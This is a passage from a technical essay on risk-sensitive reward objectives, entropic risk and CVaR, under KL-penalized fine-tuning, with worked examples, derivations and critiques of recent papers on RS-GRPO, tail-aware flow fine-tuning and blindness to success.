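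The asymmetry is much greater for responses outside this range. If we add a response with reward −1 and the reference policy gives each of the four responses probability 1/4, the Gibbs policy produces the new response 10.2% of the time, while the entropic policy with λ = 2 produces it about once in 25,000 samples. At the high end, if c* stayed at 0.815, no response could have an implied reward more than 0.05 above that of the good response, however high its reward.

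### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives exponential utility as u(t) = (1 − exp(−λt))/λ and entropic risk as the certainty equivalent u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). Since u⁻¹ is increasing, the policy with the highest expected utility also has the highest certainty equivalent. Granados and Pacheco note in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) that many reinforcement learning methods rely on this equivalence and optimize the expected exponential instead of entropic risk.

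A KL penalty breaks the equivalence, because the size of the objective now matters as well as the ranking of policies. Suppose we maximize E[u(r(Y))] − β′ KL(π‖π_ref). This is an ordinary expected-reward problem with u(r) as the reward, so its solution is a Gibbs policy:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( −exp(−λ r(y)) / (λβ′) ).

It matches the entropic policy exactly when

β′ = β exp(−λc*).

Maximizing the certainty equivalent gives the same policy as maximizing expected utility with a KL weight β′ that depends on the solution. In the running example with λ = 2, β′ is 0.392. Keeping the weight at 2 would give the policy (0.284, 0.353, 0.363), which is much closer to the reference.

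The certainty equivalent is also the version that suits preference data, because comparisons cannot detect a constant added to every reward. With λ = 2, adding 5 to every reward shrinks all differences in utility by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000. The expected-utility policy at a fixed β′ then becomes almost identical to the reference policy. The entropic policy does not change, because c* rises by 5 and the matching β′ shrinks by the same factor as the utility differences.

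### A trap for training

Entropic risk is convex in the policy, so the objective can have several local maxima. An example with two responses shows how much this can matter. Let the rewards be 0 and 1, the reference probabilities 1/2 each, λ = 10 and β = 1. Let p be the probability of the response with reward 0.

| p | Certainty equivalent | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (reference) | 0.069 | 0 | 0.069 |
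| 0.444 | 0.081 | 0.006 | 0.075 |
| 0.25 | 0.139 | 0.131 | 0.008 |
| 0.028 | 0.357 | 0.565 | −0.208 |
| 0.001 | 0.686 | 0.685 | 0.001 |
| near 0 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The objective has a local maximum at p = 0.444 and a global maximum so close to p = 0 that the bad response would never appear in practice. Gradient ascent from the reference policy stops at the local maximum, and so does repeated linearization with η = β. The resulting policy gives the bad response 44% of the time, even though λ = 10 represents a strong aversion to risk.

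This happens because the certainty equivalent is roughly −0.1 log p while p is well above exp(−10), so each halving of p adds about 0.069. The first halving, from 0.5 to 0.25, also adds 0.131 to the KL penalty, so it lowers the objective. But the total KL penalty can never exceed log 2 ≈ 0.693, whereas the certainty equivalent can rise to 1. The objective does not get back to 0.075 until the bad response is rarer than about 1 in 2,300.

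Weakening the aversion to risk or changing β does not always fix this. In this example, training from the reference ends at the worse of two local maxima when β is between about 0.36 and 1.34. Below that range, there is no local maximum near the reference, and gradient ascent reaches the global maximum. Above it, the maximum near the reference is the better of the two. The running example has the same problem at λ = 5. The policy at a local maximum gives the bad response 25% of the time and scores 0.242, while the best policy almost never gives it and scores 0.337.

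The two maxima correspond to expected-utility problems with different KL weights, β′ = 0.444 and β′ = 0.000045. To find the better one, we can scan the benchmark b over the range of rewards and compare the values of

F(b) = b + 1/λ + β log E_ref[ exp( −exp(−λ(r(Y) − b)) / (λβ) ) ].

The gradient is also hard to estimate from samples, because it weights each response by exp(−λ(r − c)). The policy described earlier earns a reward of 1 except once in 10,000 times, when it earns −100. At λ = 0.1, the ordinary response has weight 0.29 and the bad one about 7,100. If a training algorithm draws 16 responses and divides each exponential by their average, no weight can exceed 16. The bad response would appear in only 0.16% of such groups, and even then its weight would be hundreds of times too small. Methods that learn the expected exponential with a neural network run into numerical trouble too.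 In a simple balancing task, Granados and Pacheco found that the estimates and gradients nearly vanished for risk-averse settings and became orders of magnitude too large for risk-seeking ones. They stabilized training by having the network represent the logarithm instead.

### Whole responses, single tokens and the choice of λ

So far c has been a certainty equivalent of the reward for a complete response. One could instead reapply it at every token, as Zhang and colleagues do with their risk functional. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, call the first criterion static and the second nested. The two differ in the tasks that paper studies, where a discount factor δ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Calculating the static criterion exactly, step by step, requires a risk aversion of λδ^t at step t, while the nested criterion keeps it at λ. For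 a risk-averse agent, the nested value is never higher than the static one.

A language model usually gets one reward at the end, with no discount (δ = 1). The required risk aversion is then λ at every step, and the two criteria give the same number, so applying entropic risk to tokens instead of complete responses does not change what it measures. This also follows from the law of iterated expectations, because averaging exp(−λr) over the last token, then the one before it, and so on gives the average over complete responses.

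Jonnalagadda and colleagues first train a policy for expected return and measure the mean and variance of its return. They then set the size of the risk parameter to a chosen fraction of |mean|/variance. This rule does not work for rewards learned from comparisons, because adding a constant to every reward changes the ratio without changing anything observable. For the Gibbs policy in the running example, the ratio is 1.320/0.590, or about 2.2, and adding 5 to every reward raises it to 10.7.

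Their theoretical bounds are more useful here because they depend on the range of rewards, R, and not on the mean. If λ is at most 8ε/R², the certainty equivalent is within ε of the mean for every policy. With rewards from 0 to 2, λ = 0.2 guarantees a difference of at most 0.1. Under a second bound, entropic risk behaves much like mean–variance if λ is at most 12 times the variance divided by R³, because all the higher-order terms together are then at most half the size of the variance term. Under the uniform reference policy, this condition holds for λ up to 1. These are worst-case guarantees, so a larger λ may still be reasonable, but above the second bound it would be unwise to treat λ as simply a weight on variance.

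### The risk-seeking sign

Replacing λ with −γ gives the risk-seeking objective (1/γ) log E[exp(γ r(Y))], with γ > 0. As γ grows, it tends to the best possible reward. The optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( exp(γ(r(y) − c*)) / (γβ) ) / Z,

and now the gaps among good responses are the ones that stretch. This objective is concave in the policy, so the trap disappears and there is only one solution.

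For the running example at γ = 2, the policy is (0.269, 0.286, 0.445), with c* = 1.642 and implied gaps of 0.12 and 0.88. Although the objective favours high rewards, the good response is less likely than under the Gibbs policy. This is because a policy that gives the good response 44.5% of the time already has a certainty equivalent fairly close to 2, so there is less to gain by making it more frequent.

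With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the implied gap between the two has a simple form. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the gap is

(exp(γ) − 1) / ( γ(1 − p + p exp(γ)) ).

At γ = 2 this is 1.95 when p = 0.1, 0.76 when p = 0.5 and 0.47 when p = 0.9. It equals 1, the value under expected reward, at p ≈ 0.34. Problems that the policy solves less often than that get more weight than under expected reward, and the others get less. With β = 0.5 again, if the reference model solves a hard problem 10% of the time, the optimal risk-seeking policy solves it 40.1% of the time, close to the 39.5% from optimizing pass@4. If the reference model solves an easy problem 80% of the time, the risk-seeking policy solves it 91.1% of the time, compared with 80.9% from optimizing pass@4, because pass@4 gives little reward for further progress on easy problems.

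### Risk-sensitive GRPO on reasoning tasks

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, used this objective to train models on mathematics. They started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares the reward of each with the group's average. This difference is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a response. Their version, RS-GRPO, changes only the advantage, to

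A_i = (1/γ) [ exp(γ r_i) / average_j exp(γ r_j) − 1 ].

As γ goes to 0, this becomes the usual r_i minus the average.

The experiments used no KL penalty, so the formula for π* does not apply to them. Without a penalty, a policy that always answers correctly is optimal for every γ, so γ can only affect how training proceeds and which policy it reaches after a limited number of steps.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the route training takes matters because a pretrained model starts with most of its probability on certain kinds of answers. In their example with 100 actions, the best action has reward 1.0, but the initial policy is concentrated around another with reward 0.6. Training stayed at 0.6 with γ = 0 and the other values tested below 4, but reached 1.0 with values of 4 and above. Training for expected reward stalled because each step used only 16 samples, and a policy concentrated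 elsewhere rarely tries the best action. The stalled policy is not at a true local maximum, unlike the one in the risk-averse example, because expected reward is linear in the action probabilities. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, even with exact gradients, a gradient step on expected reward can lower the probability of the best action, because it can favor a common action that is only better than average. A large enough γ always avoids this, but beyond some point increasing γ further makes each step smaller.

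For the main experiments, they trained five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, sampling 16 responses per prompt. An automatic answer check gave each response a reward of 1 or 0. The table gives pass@1 / pass@32 in percent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, at γ = 2.

| Model and training data | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
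| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

The gain in pass@32 is expected, since RS-GRPO gives hard problems more weight. The gain in pass@1 is more surprising because ordinary GRPO optimizes pass@1 directly, and this gain supports the argument that ordinary training gets stuck. However, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the DeepMath data, two methods designed for pass@k had higher pass@32 (51.0 and 49.8) than RS-GRPO (48.3), though their pass@1 was lower. With hundreds of attempts per problem, RS-GRPO also failed to beat the untrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

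Jiang and colleagues tried lowering γ during training and raising it for harder prompts, but neither improved pass@1 over a fixed γ of 2. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, had more success varying γ within a response. They used diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in several tokens at a time, and set γ higher while most of the text was still masked. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, their method reached 9.6% pass@1 on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 3.9% for GRPO. They chose checkpoints and schedules using the evaluation results, so the scores are probably somewhat too high, although they chose GRPO's checkpoints the same way.

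Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, come closer to the KL-penalized setting. They keep training a model on a single scientific or engineering problem, where only the best solution counts, and penalize KL divergence from the starting model. They write the objective as log E[exp(γr)], omitting the factor 1/γ. This makes no difference without a penalty, but with a penalty of weight w, omitting the factor makes the effective β equal to w/γ. Raising γ therefore makes the objective more risk-seeking and also weakens the penalty relative to the reward. Their method produced a GPU program that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100 chip, against 4,531 for the best human entry. The method also used a search procedure that reuses earlier solutions, so this result alone does not show how much the objective contributed.

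Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose one γ for all tasks. A large value made early training unstable, and a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. *CURIO* (2026) adds that a large γ may reduce exploration of directions that look promising but do not yet score well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjust γ for each group of responses, so that the weights exp(γr), once normalized, have a KL divergence of log 2 from uniform weights. Putting equal weight on half of the responses and none on the rest gives the same divergence. Such a γ exists only when fewer than half of the responses tie for the highest reward. Otherwise the weights stay spread over at least half of the group however large γ becomes, and the divergence never reaches log 2. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) incorrectly states that a suitable γ exists whenever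 the rewards in a group are not all equal. Ties are rare with continuous scores such as running times, but with correct-or-incorrect rewards the rule would fail whenever at least half of the responses in a group are correct.

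## CVaR over the responses a policy samples

Unlike entropic risk, CVaR at level α ignores every response outside the worst α-fraction. As an optimized certainty equivalent it has u(s) = min(s, 0)/α, and we will call its benchmark the threshold and write it as t*. Putting this u into the general formula for the optimal policy, with the KL penalty outside, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( −(t* − r(y))₊ / (αβ) ) / Z,

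where (x)₊ means max(x, 0). Since −(t* − r)₊ is the same as min(r, t*) − t*, and normalization removes the constant, we can also write

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( min(r(y), t*) / (αβ) ).

This is a Gibbs policy with the reward capped at t*, so all responses above the threshold keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. Below the threshold, the effective KL weight is αβ instead of β, so at α = 0.1 a given difference in reward changes the log-odds ten times as much as it would under expected reward.

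The threshold t* must be an α-quantile of the reward under π*, meaning that at most a fraction α of responses have rewards below t* and at least a fraction α have rewards at or below it. If the reward distribution is continuous, exactly a fraction α of responses have rewards below t*.

For the running example with β = 2, trying each possible threshold gives:

| α | t* | Bad | Middling | Good | Implied gap, bad to middling | Implied gap, middling to good |
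|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gibbs) | no cap | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.43 | 2 | 0.069 | 0.222 | 0.709 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.41 | 1 | 0.129 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 2.44 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 10 | 0 |

At α = 0.1 the policy almost never produces the bad response, and it no longer favors the good response over the middling one. Read as a Bradley–Terry reward, the implied reward means that annotators prefer the middling response to the bad one 99.995% of the time and are indifferent between the middling and the good one. In fact they prefer the better response 73% of the time in both pairs. CVaR removes the gap between good responses, which entropic risk only compressed.

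The bad response becomes about twice as likely when α falls from 0.43 to 0.41, although a lower α means more caution. Two strategies score equally at α ≈ 0.421. One concentrates on the good response, which gives an average of 1.17 over the worst 42% of responses and a KL penalty of 0.69. The other only avoids the bad response, which gives an average of 0.69 and a penalty of 0.21. Below α ≈ 0.421, the second strategy scores higher and the optimal policy jumps to it. Lowering α therefore does not always make a specific failure rarer.

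### The upper tail

For the average over the best α-fraction, the optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − t*)₊ / (αβ) ) / Z.

In this case, responses below the threshold keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy, and the policy shifts probability toward those above it. Wang and colleagues prove both formulas for bounded rewards with a continuous distribution. The formulas also hold for discrete rewards, but then the share of responses beyond the threshold need not equal α.

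In the running example at α = 1/2, the upper-tail policy is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), with a threshold of 1.307. The good response fills the best half exactly, so making it more likely would add to the penalty without raising the objective. At α = 0.1, the optimal policy is the reference policy itself, because the reference policy already gives the good response a third of the time, which is more than enough to fill the best tenth.

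### Finding the threshold before training

Tail-aware Flow Fine-Tuning, the method of Wang and colleagues, applies the search over one number described earlier. Its first stage finds the t that maximizes

F(t) = t + β log E_ref[ exp( −(t − r(Y))₊ / (αβ) ) ],

or minimizes the corresponding function for the upper tail. The second runs ordinary KL-penalized fine-tuning once, with −(t* − r)₊/α or (r − t*)₊/α as the reward. The threshold stays fixed during this stage. In Flow Density Control, the method of De Santi and colleagues, it changes every round, and Wang and colleagues found in a small two-dimensional example that the resulting distributions swung back and forth before settling.

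A small error in the estimated threshold has a limited effect on the policy. If the estimate is off by δ, the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the policy the estimate produces is at most 2δ/(αβ). With α = 0.1 and β = 2, an error of 0.01 gives a divergence of at most 0.1.

In their simplest test, they compute each optimal policy by reweighting 10,000 samples, so no training is needed. The reward is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, with β = 1 and α = 0.2.

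| Policy | Mean reward | Worst 20% | Best 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | −1.98 | 1.99 |
| Expected reward | 2.03 | 0.03 | 4.06 |
| Lower-tail CVaR | 2.00 | 1.23 | 3.08 |
| Upper-tail CVaR | 1.26 | −1.80 | 6.31 |

The lower-tail policy improves the worst fifth of responses by 1.2 and barely lowers the mean reward. It does this by moving further from the original distribution, with a KL divergence of about 1.44 compared with 1.00 for the expected-reward policy.

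The lower-tail figures agree with the exact solution to this example, but the upper-tail figures do not. The exact upper-tail policy has its threshold at 5.28, and its best fifth averages 10.0 instead of 6.31. Ten thousand draws from the original distribution usually contain nothing above 6, so reweighting them cannot produce that policy. The lower tail avoids this problem because its weights never exceed 1 and its threshold, 1.46, lies where the original model produces plenty of samples.

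#### Images

For the lower tail, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 with α = 0.2. The reward was ImageReward, a model trained on human ratings of how good an image is and how well it fits its prompt. They estimated the threshold from 10,000 images and gave each method 82 GPU-hours, enough for 1,600 training steps. Flow Density Control had to split these steps into two rounds.

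| Method | Mean reward | Worst 20% | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.271 | −1.147 | 0.350 |
| Expected reward | 0.852 | −0.370 | 0.306 |
| Flow Density Control | 0.633 | −0.604 | 0.321 |
| Tail-aware Flow Fine-Tuning | 0.850 | −0.306 | 0.289 |

Most of the improvement in the worst fifth came from fine-tuning itself. The tail objective added another 0.064, which is the difference between two figures that each have a stated uncertainty of about 0.03. It also reduced diversity a little further. The two methods tied in the rerun by Bobrin and colleagues.

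The threshold in this experiment also looks wrong. Wang and colleagues multiplied ImageReward by 100 and set β = 1, which is equivalent to β = 0.01 on the original scale. They report a threshold of 0.70. F(t) can never exceed t, so it is at most 0.70 there, while F(1) is at least 1 + 0.01 log P_ref(r ≥ 1). This lower bound exceeds 0.70 unless fewer than one in 10 trillion of the original model's images have a reward of at least 1. The search for the threshold probably used the unscaled reward with β = 1. For a normal distribution with the same mean and worst-fifth average as the original model's rewards, that would give a threshold of about 0.8. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a sensible cap on the reward, but the model was not trained toward the optimum of the stated objective.

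They also used a single threshold for all prompts. On an easy prompt, where nearly every image scores above 0.70, nearly every image gets the same capped reward. The cap has no effect on a hard prompt where no image reaches 0.70.

#### Molecules

The upper-tail experiment aimed to improve the best 10% of the three-dimensional molecules that FlowMol generates, rewarding low energy as a measure of stability. Few molecules exceed the final threshold at first, so Wang and colleagues began by optimizing the ordinary mean and gradually narrowed the tail over 120 training steps. They generated 2,000 molecules in each of three runs. The best 10% had an average reward of 183.4, compared with 172.5 for Flow Density Control, 167.1 for expected-reward training and 161.5 for the original model.

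The first two of these figures have stated uncertainties of 15.8 and 11.8, so their ranges overlap. The best molecule shown for the method scores 5,059. If it was among the evaluated samples, it alone added about 30 to the average of its run and about 10 to the average over three runs, nearly the whole lead over Flow Density Control. The evidence that the method keeps molecules chemically valid is better. About 86% were valid, compared with 78% after expected-reward training and 87% for the original model. Aiming at the best 1% instead lowered validity to about 62%, with large differences between runs.

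When Bobrin and colleagues reconstructed this experiment, they had the same sampling problem as in the two-dimensional test. The search settled on thresholds so high that only one of 9,988 usable molecules from the original model exceeded them. No molecule generated in training did, so the tail reward contributed no gradient. After training, the best tenth of molecules averaged 90.8 on the unscaled reward, below the original model's 94.9. This shows that an upper-tail threshold can be correct for a sample but useless for training. It does not show that the method fails in general, and the researchers describe it as a limitation of their reconstruction.

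### The threshold search is not concave

F need not be concave for the lower tail, although Wang and colleagues claim it is. The second derivative shows where concavity fails.

For a given t, let π_t be the policy proportional to π_ref exp(−(t − r)₊/(αβ)). Let P be the probability that it produces a reward below t, and let f(t) be the density of its rewards at t. The first derivative is

F′(t) = 1 − P/α.

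Raising t affects P in two ways. Responses with rewards just above t now count as below it, which raises P at rate f(t). The responses already below t also lose weight relative to those above it, which lowers P at rate P(1 − P)/(αβ). Hence

F″(t) = P(1 − P)/(βα²) − f(t)/α.

The first term is positive, so F curves upward wherever the density is low enough. In the published proof, the loss of weight raises P, which is a sign error. The proof also omits the term for responses that cross the threshold.

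The following counterexample satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Suppose half of the reference policy's rewards cluster around 0 and half around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each cluster and the far tails cut off to keep rewards bounded. Take α = 0.1 and β = 1.445. Halfway between the clusters, the density is almost zero and F″ is about 2.

At a stationary point P = α, so the second derivative there is [(1 − α)/β − f(t)]/α. The point can therefore be a maximum only if f(t), the density at the threshold, is at least (1 − α)/β. Maxima lie within clusters of rewards, and any stationary point in a gap between two clusters is a minimum. If the reference model's rewards form several clusters, each may have its own local maximum.

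Wang and colleagues' guarantee for a gradient search over t assumes concavity, so it does not hold for the lower tail. In their example with normal variables, F happens to have a single maximum, and the search works. For the upper tail, the correct second derivative is Q(1 − Q)/(βα²) + f(t)/α, where Q is the probability of a reward above t. Both terms are nonnegative, so the function is convex, as they claim. Their proof omits the density term, f(t)/α, here too, which makes their bound on the curvature too small, but their conclusion still holds.

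#### Searching only the observed rewards

Bobrin and colleagues solve the lower-tail problem exactly for a finite sample, where some observed reward is always a best threshold. There is no density between two neighboring rewards, so F is convex there and is highest at one of the two ends. F also rises up to the smallest reward and falls beyond the largest.

After sorting the rewards, one can compute F at all of them with running sums, so even a large sample takes little time. The rule also holds for penalties other than KL, but it is exact only for the sample. If two thresholds score almost equally, as in the running example near α = 0.42, a new sample may reverse their order and produce a very different policy.

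Bobrin and colleagues use points in a plane that contains two rings to illustrate why it helps to know the target in advance. The reward is 1 − d², where d is the distance to the nearer ring, and the objective is CVaR over the worst 20% with a KL penalty. They computed the optimal distribution numerically and compared it with the output of three training methods, all of which used the same capped reward. Flow Density Control achieved the highest CVaR but missed the right-hand ring. Implicit Tilt Matching, which learns the reweighted distribution without reward gradients, covered both rings but put more samples on some arcs than on others. Their own method, which trains on weighted samples, came closest to the computed distribution.

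High CVaR therefore does not show that a method has found the optimal policy. π* preserves the reference odds among all points above the threshold, so a model that abandons one ring incurs a larger KL penalty than necessary. The figures measure progress by the number of model updates and do not account for sample collection, so they do not show which method is fastest.

### A jump in the optimal policy

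With only two responses, we can follow the optimal policy as β changes. Let the rewards be 0 and 1, with reference probabilities of 1/2 each, and let α = 0.1. By the rule above, only thresholds of 0 and 1 need checking. A threshold of 0 gives the reference policy, which scores 0. A threshold of 1 scores

1 + β log[ (1 + exp(−10/β))/2 ],

which is positive when β is below about 1.445.

Above that value, the optimal policy is exactly the reference policy and gives the bad response half of the time. Just below it, the optimal policy gives the bad response with probability 0.001. Under expected reward, this probability changes smoothly with β and is 0.334 at the same value.

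The scores for β = 1.4 show why no intermediate policy is ever optimal:

| Probability of the bad response | CVaR | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.082 | −0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.368 | −0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.495 | −0.192 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.637 | 0.008 |
| 0.0008 | 0.992 | 0.687 | 0.031 |

As long as the bad response makes up at least a tenth of the output, the worst tenth contains only that response, and CVaR is 0. Reducing the bad response from 50% to 10% therefore increases the KL penalty without raising CVaR. Only the further reduction from 10% to nearly zero raises CVaR, and that gain must exceed the KL penalty for the full reduction from 50% for the change to be worthwhile.

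Gradient ascent that starts at the reference policy stays there. A small change in the policy does not change CVaR, so the reference policy is a local maximum for every positive β. Gradient ascent could also get stuck in the two-response example for entropic risk, but not when β was small enough. Repeated linearization also stays at the reference policy, because the threshold there is 0, which makes the capped reward the same for both responses.

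#### Blindness to success

The same plateau appears in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) call it blindness to success in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. The usual CVaR algorithm samples a batch, estimates the α-quantile q of its returns and weights each outcome in the worst α-fraction by its return minus q. If all of these outcomes have the same return, every weight is zero and the policy does not change. Better outcomes in the batch have no effect because the algorithm discards them.

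In the two-response example with batches of 16, the estimated quantile is 0 whenever a batch contains two or more bad responses, and the gradient is then zero. The gradient is also zero if the batch contains no bad responses. The policy is therefore updated only when a batch contains exactly one bad response, which happens on average once in 4,096 batches sampled from the reference policy.

Greenberg and colleagues give a general bound on the chance of escape. Suppose the worst fraction κ of outcomes all have the same return, and κ is greater than α. With N samples per batch, the probability that the algorithm gets a nonzero gradient at least once in n steps is at most n exp(−2N(κ − α)²). For κ = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, the bound is below one in 10 million even after a million steps.

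Their main example is a maze with a short route and a long one. Reaching the target earns 16 points, but in 20% of episodes a guard on the short route demands a payment that averages 32. The short route has the higher average return, and the long one has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05. The standard algorithm learned neither route. At one stage, 90% of its episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, so the worst 5% all had the same low return and gave the algorithm nothing to learn from.

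*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) points out that this problem is easy to miss under the continuous rewards that theorists often assume. Language models are often trained with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. CVaR at α = 0.1 then has no gradient on any prompt that the model gets wrong more than 10% of the time, and these are the prompts on which it most needs to improve.

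#### Ways off the plateau

Greenberg and colleagues start training with α = 1, which is ordinary expected reward, and lower α gradually. They also sample difficult conditions more often, such as episodes in which the guard is present. In the two-response example with β = 1.4, if the policy reaches its optimum at each stage, the probability of the bad response falls from 0.329 at α = 1 to 0.193 at α = 0.5, 0.027 at α = 0.2 and finally the global optimum of 0.0008 at α = 0.1.

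With β = 2, the same schedule ends with the bad response at probability 0.0067. This policy is no longer optimal, since it scores −0.37 and the reference policy scores 0. But most people who chose a risk-averse objective would presumably prefer it to the reference policy, which gives the bad response 50% of the time. I think the problem here is the objective, or the choice of β, more than the schedule.

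Another remedy is to keep the threshold fixed as the policy changes. Luo and Delage's return capping maximizes the average of min(return, q*), where q* is the quantile under the optimal policy. In the two-response example with β = 1.4, q* is 1. Capping at 1 changes neither reward, so every bad response in a batch counts against the policy and training can begin at once. The first stage of Tail-aware Flow Fine-Tuning supplies such a threshold only if the search covers all the observed rewards. A search that starts at the reference policy's quantile, which is 0, stays there. Luo and Delage add a second objective, the average of the quantiles below level α, which has the same value as CVaR but which they can learn step by step from all the samples.

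### The worst-case limit

As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the worst reward that the policy can produce. The factor exp(−(t − r)₊/(αβ)) then goes to 0 for every response below t and stays at 1 for the rest. The optimal policy becomes the reference policy conditioned on a reward of at least t, and the best t maximizes

t + β log P_ref(r ≥ t).

This policy can be sampled without any training, by drawing from the reference model until a response has a reward of at least t. The second term is the KL penalty for this filtering, and it depends only on the share of responses that pass. Raising the guaranteed reward t by one unit is worth the added penalty if it rejects less than a fraction 1 − exp(−1/β) of the responses that passed before.

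With β = 2 this fraction is 39%. In the running example, rejecting the bad response removes a third of the output and raises the worst reward from 0 to 1, so it is worthwhile. Rejecting the middling response as well would remove half of what is left, which is more than 39%, so it is not worthwhile. The optimal policy is therefore (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the policy at α = 0.1 is already very close to it. Entropic risk also tends to the worst reward as λ grows, and its optimal policy has the same limit in this example.

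If rewards are continuous, the best threshold is a point where the density of the reference rewards, divided by the share of rewards above that point, equals 1/β. For standard normal rewards and β = 1, the threshold is about 0.30, so the filter keeps 38% of responses.

In this limit, the optimal policy can give zero probability to a response that the reference model produces, which never happens with a smooth risk functional. The implied reward is then minus infinity below the threshold and constant above it, so it shows only whether a response's original reward is above the threshold.

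## Duality between risk measures and divergence penalties

Entropic risk and CVaR can each also be defined using an imagined adversary who changes the distribution of rewards and is penalized for the change. For entropic risk the penalty is a KL divergence, the same quantity that keeps a policy near its reference. A KL penalty therefore already makes a policy robust to certain errors in the reward function, as some researchers argue, but their argument does not extend to bad responses.

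### The dual representation

Let X be a reward whose outcomes have distribution P, and let ρ be a risk functional with three properties. Raising some rewards never lowers ρ. Adding a constant to every reward raises ρ by that constant. And if one averages two gambles outcome by outcome, the result is worth at least the average of their two values, so diversification never hurts. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, proved a representation theorem for such functionals. Chouzenoux, Gérard and Pesquet (2019), in *General Risk Measures for Robust Machine Learning*, write it out for finitely many outcomes. With higher numbers better, it is

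ρ(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + A(Q) }.

Here Q ranges over all distributions on the same outcomes, and A(Q) is the adversary's penalty for replacing P with Q. The adversary chooses Q to minimize the total, so a high A(Q) discourages that choice. Finance texts usually define a risk measure as −ρ(X), the maximum over Q of expected loss minus the penalty A(Q).

For CVaR at level α, the penalty is zero if Q makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as P does, and infinite otherwise. At α = 1/2, the adversary can at most double each probability. In the running example, with the uniform reference policy, the most damaging Q is (2/3, 1/3, 0), and its mean of 1/3 is the CVaR.

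A penalty that takes only the values zero and infinity corresponds to a risk functional that scales with the rewards, which the finance literature calls coherent. Doubling every reward doubles the CVaR to 2/3. Entropic risk at λ = 1 rises only from 0.691 to 0.956, because the adversary's penalty for any given distribution stays the same while the rewards double.

Mean–variance lacks the first property because the adversary would multiply each probability by 1 − κ(X − m), which is negative once X exceeds m + 1/κ. For the lottery ticket that pays 1000 with probability 0.05, with κ = 0.01, the winning outcome would get a "probability" of −0.425. This negative weight is why the ticket's mean–variance value is −187.5 even though it cannot lose money.

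In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Weber distinguish classical risk aversion from aversion to having the wrong probabilities. A concave utility function applied to outcomes with known probabilities expresses the first, and the convexity of a risk measure expresses the second. Entropic risk expresses both, since it is the certainty equivalent of exponential utility and also has a dual representation.

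### Proof of the entropic case

For entropic risk, A(Q) = KL(Q‖P)/λ. This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and the proof repeats the derivation of the Gibbs policy with one sign changed. Write c for the entropic risk and define the tilted distribution

Q*(x) = P(x) exp(−λx) / E_P[exp(−λX)] = P(x) exp(−λ(x − c)).

Taking logarithms gives log(Q/Q*) = log(Q/P) + λ(x − c) for any Q. Average this under Q, divide by λ and rearrange:

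E_Q[X] + KL(Q‖P)/λ = c + KL(Q‖Q*)/λ.

The last term is never negative and is zero only at Q = Q*, so the minimum is c and the adversary's best choice is Q*.

In the running example with λ = 1, the adversary changes the uniform distribution to (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). This lowers the mean reward from 1 to 0.425, and adding the divergence penalty of 0.266 gives 0.691. For the policy that fails once in 10,000 times with reward −100, the adversary at λ = 0.1 raises the probability of failure to 71%.

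### The value of KL-penalized training

Now apply the formula to the rewards of the reference policy, with −r in place of X and λ = 1/β. Reversing the signs turns the minimum into a maximum:

max over π of { E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) } = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)].

This value is the maximum, β log Z, from the derivation of the Gibbs policy, and it is also a risk-seeking certainty equivalent of the reference policy's rewards. In the running example, where the mean reward is 1, it is 1.522 at β = 0.5, 1.163 at β = 2 and 1.033 at β = 10. The trained policy takes the adversary's place but moves probability toward high rewards. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, cover both signs with one formula and note that the solution is an exponential reweighting in either case.

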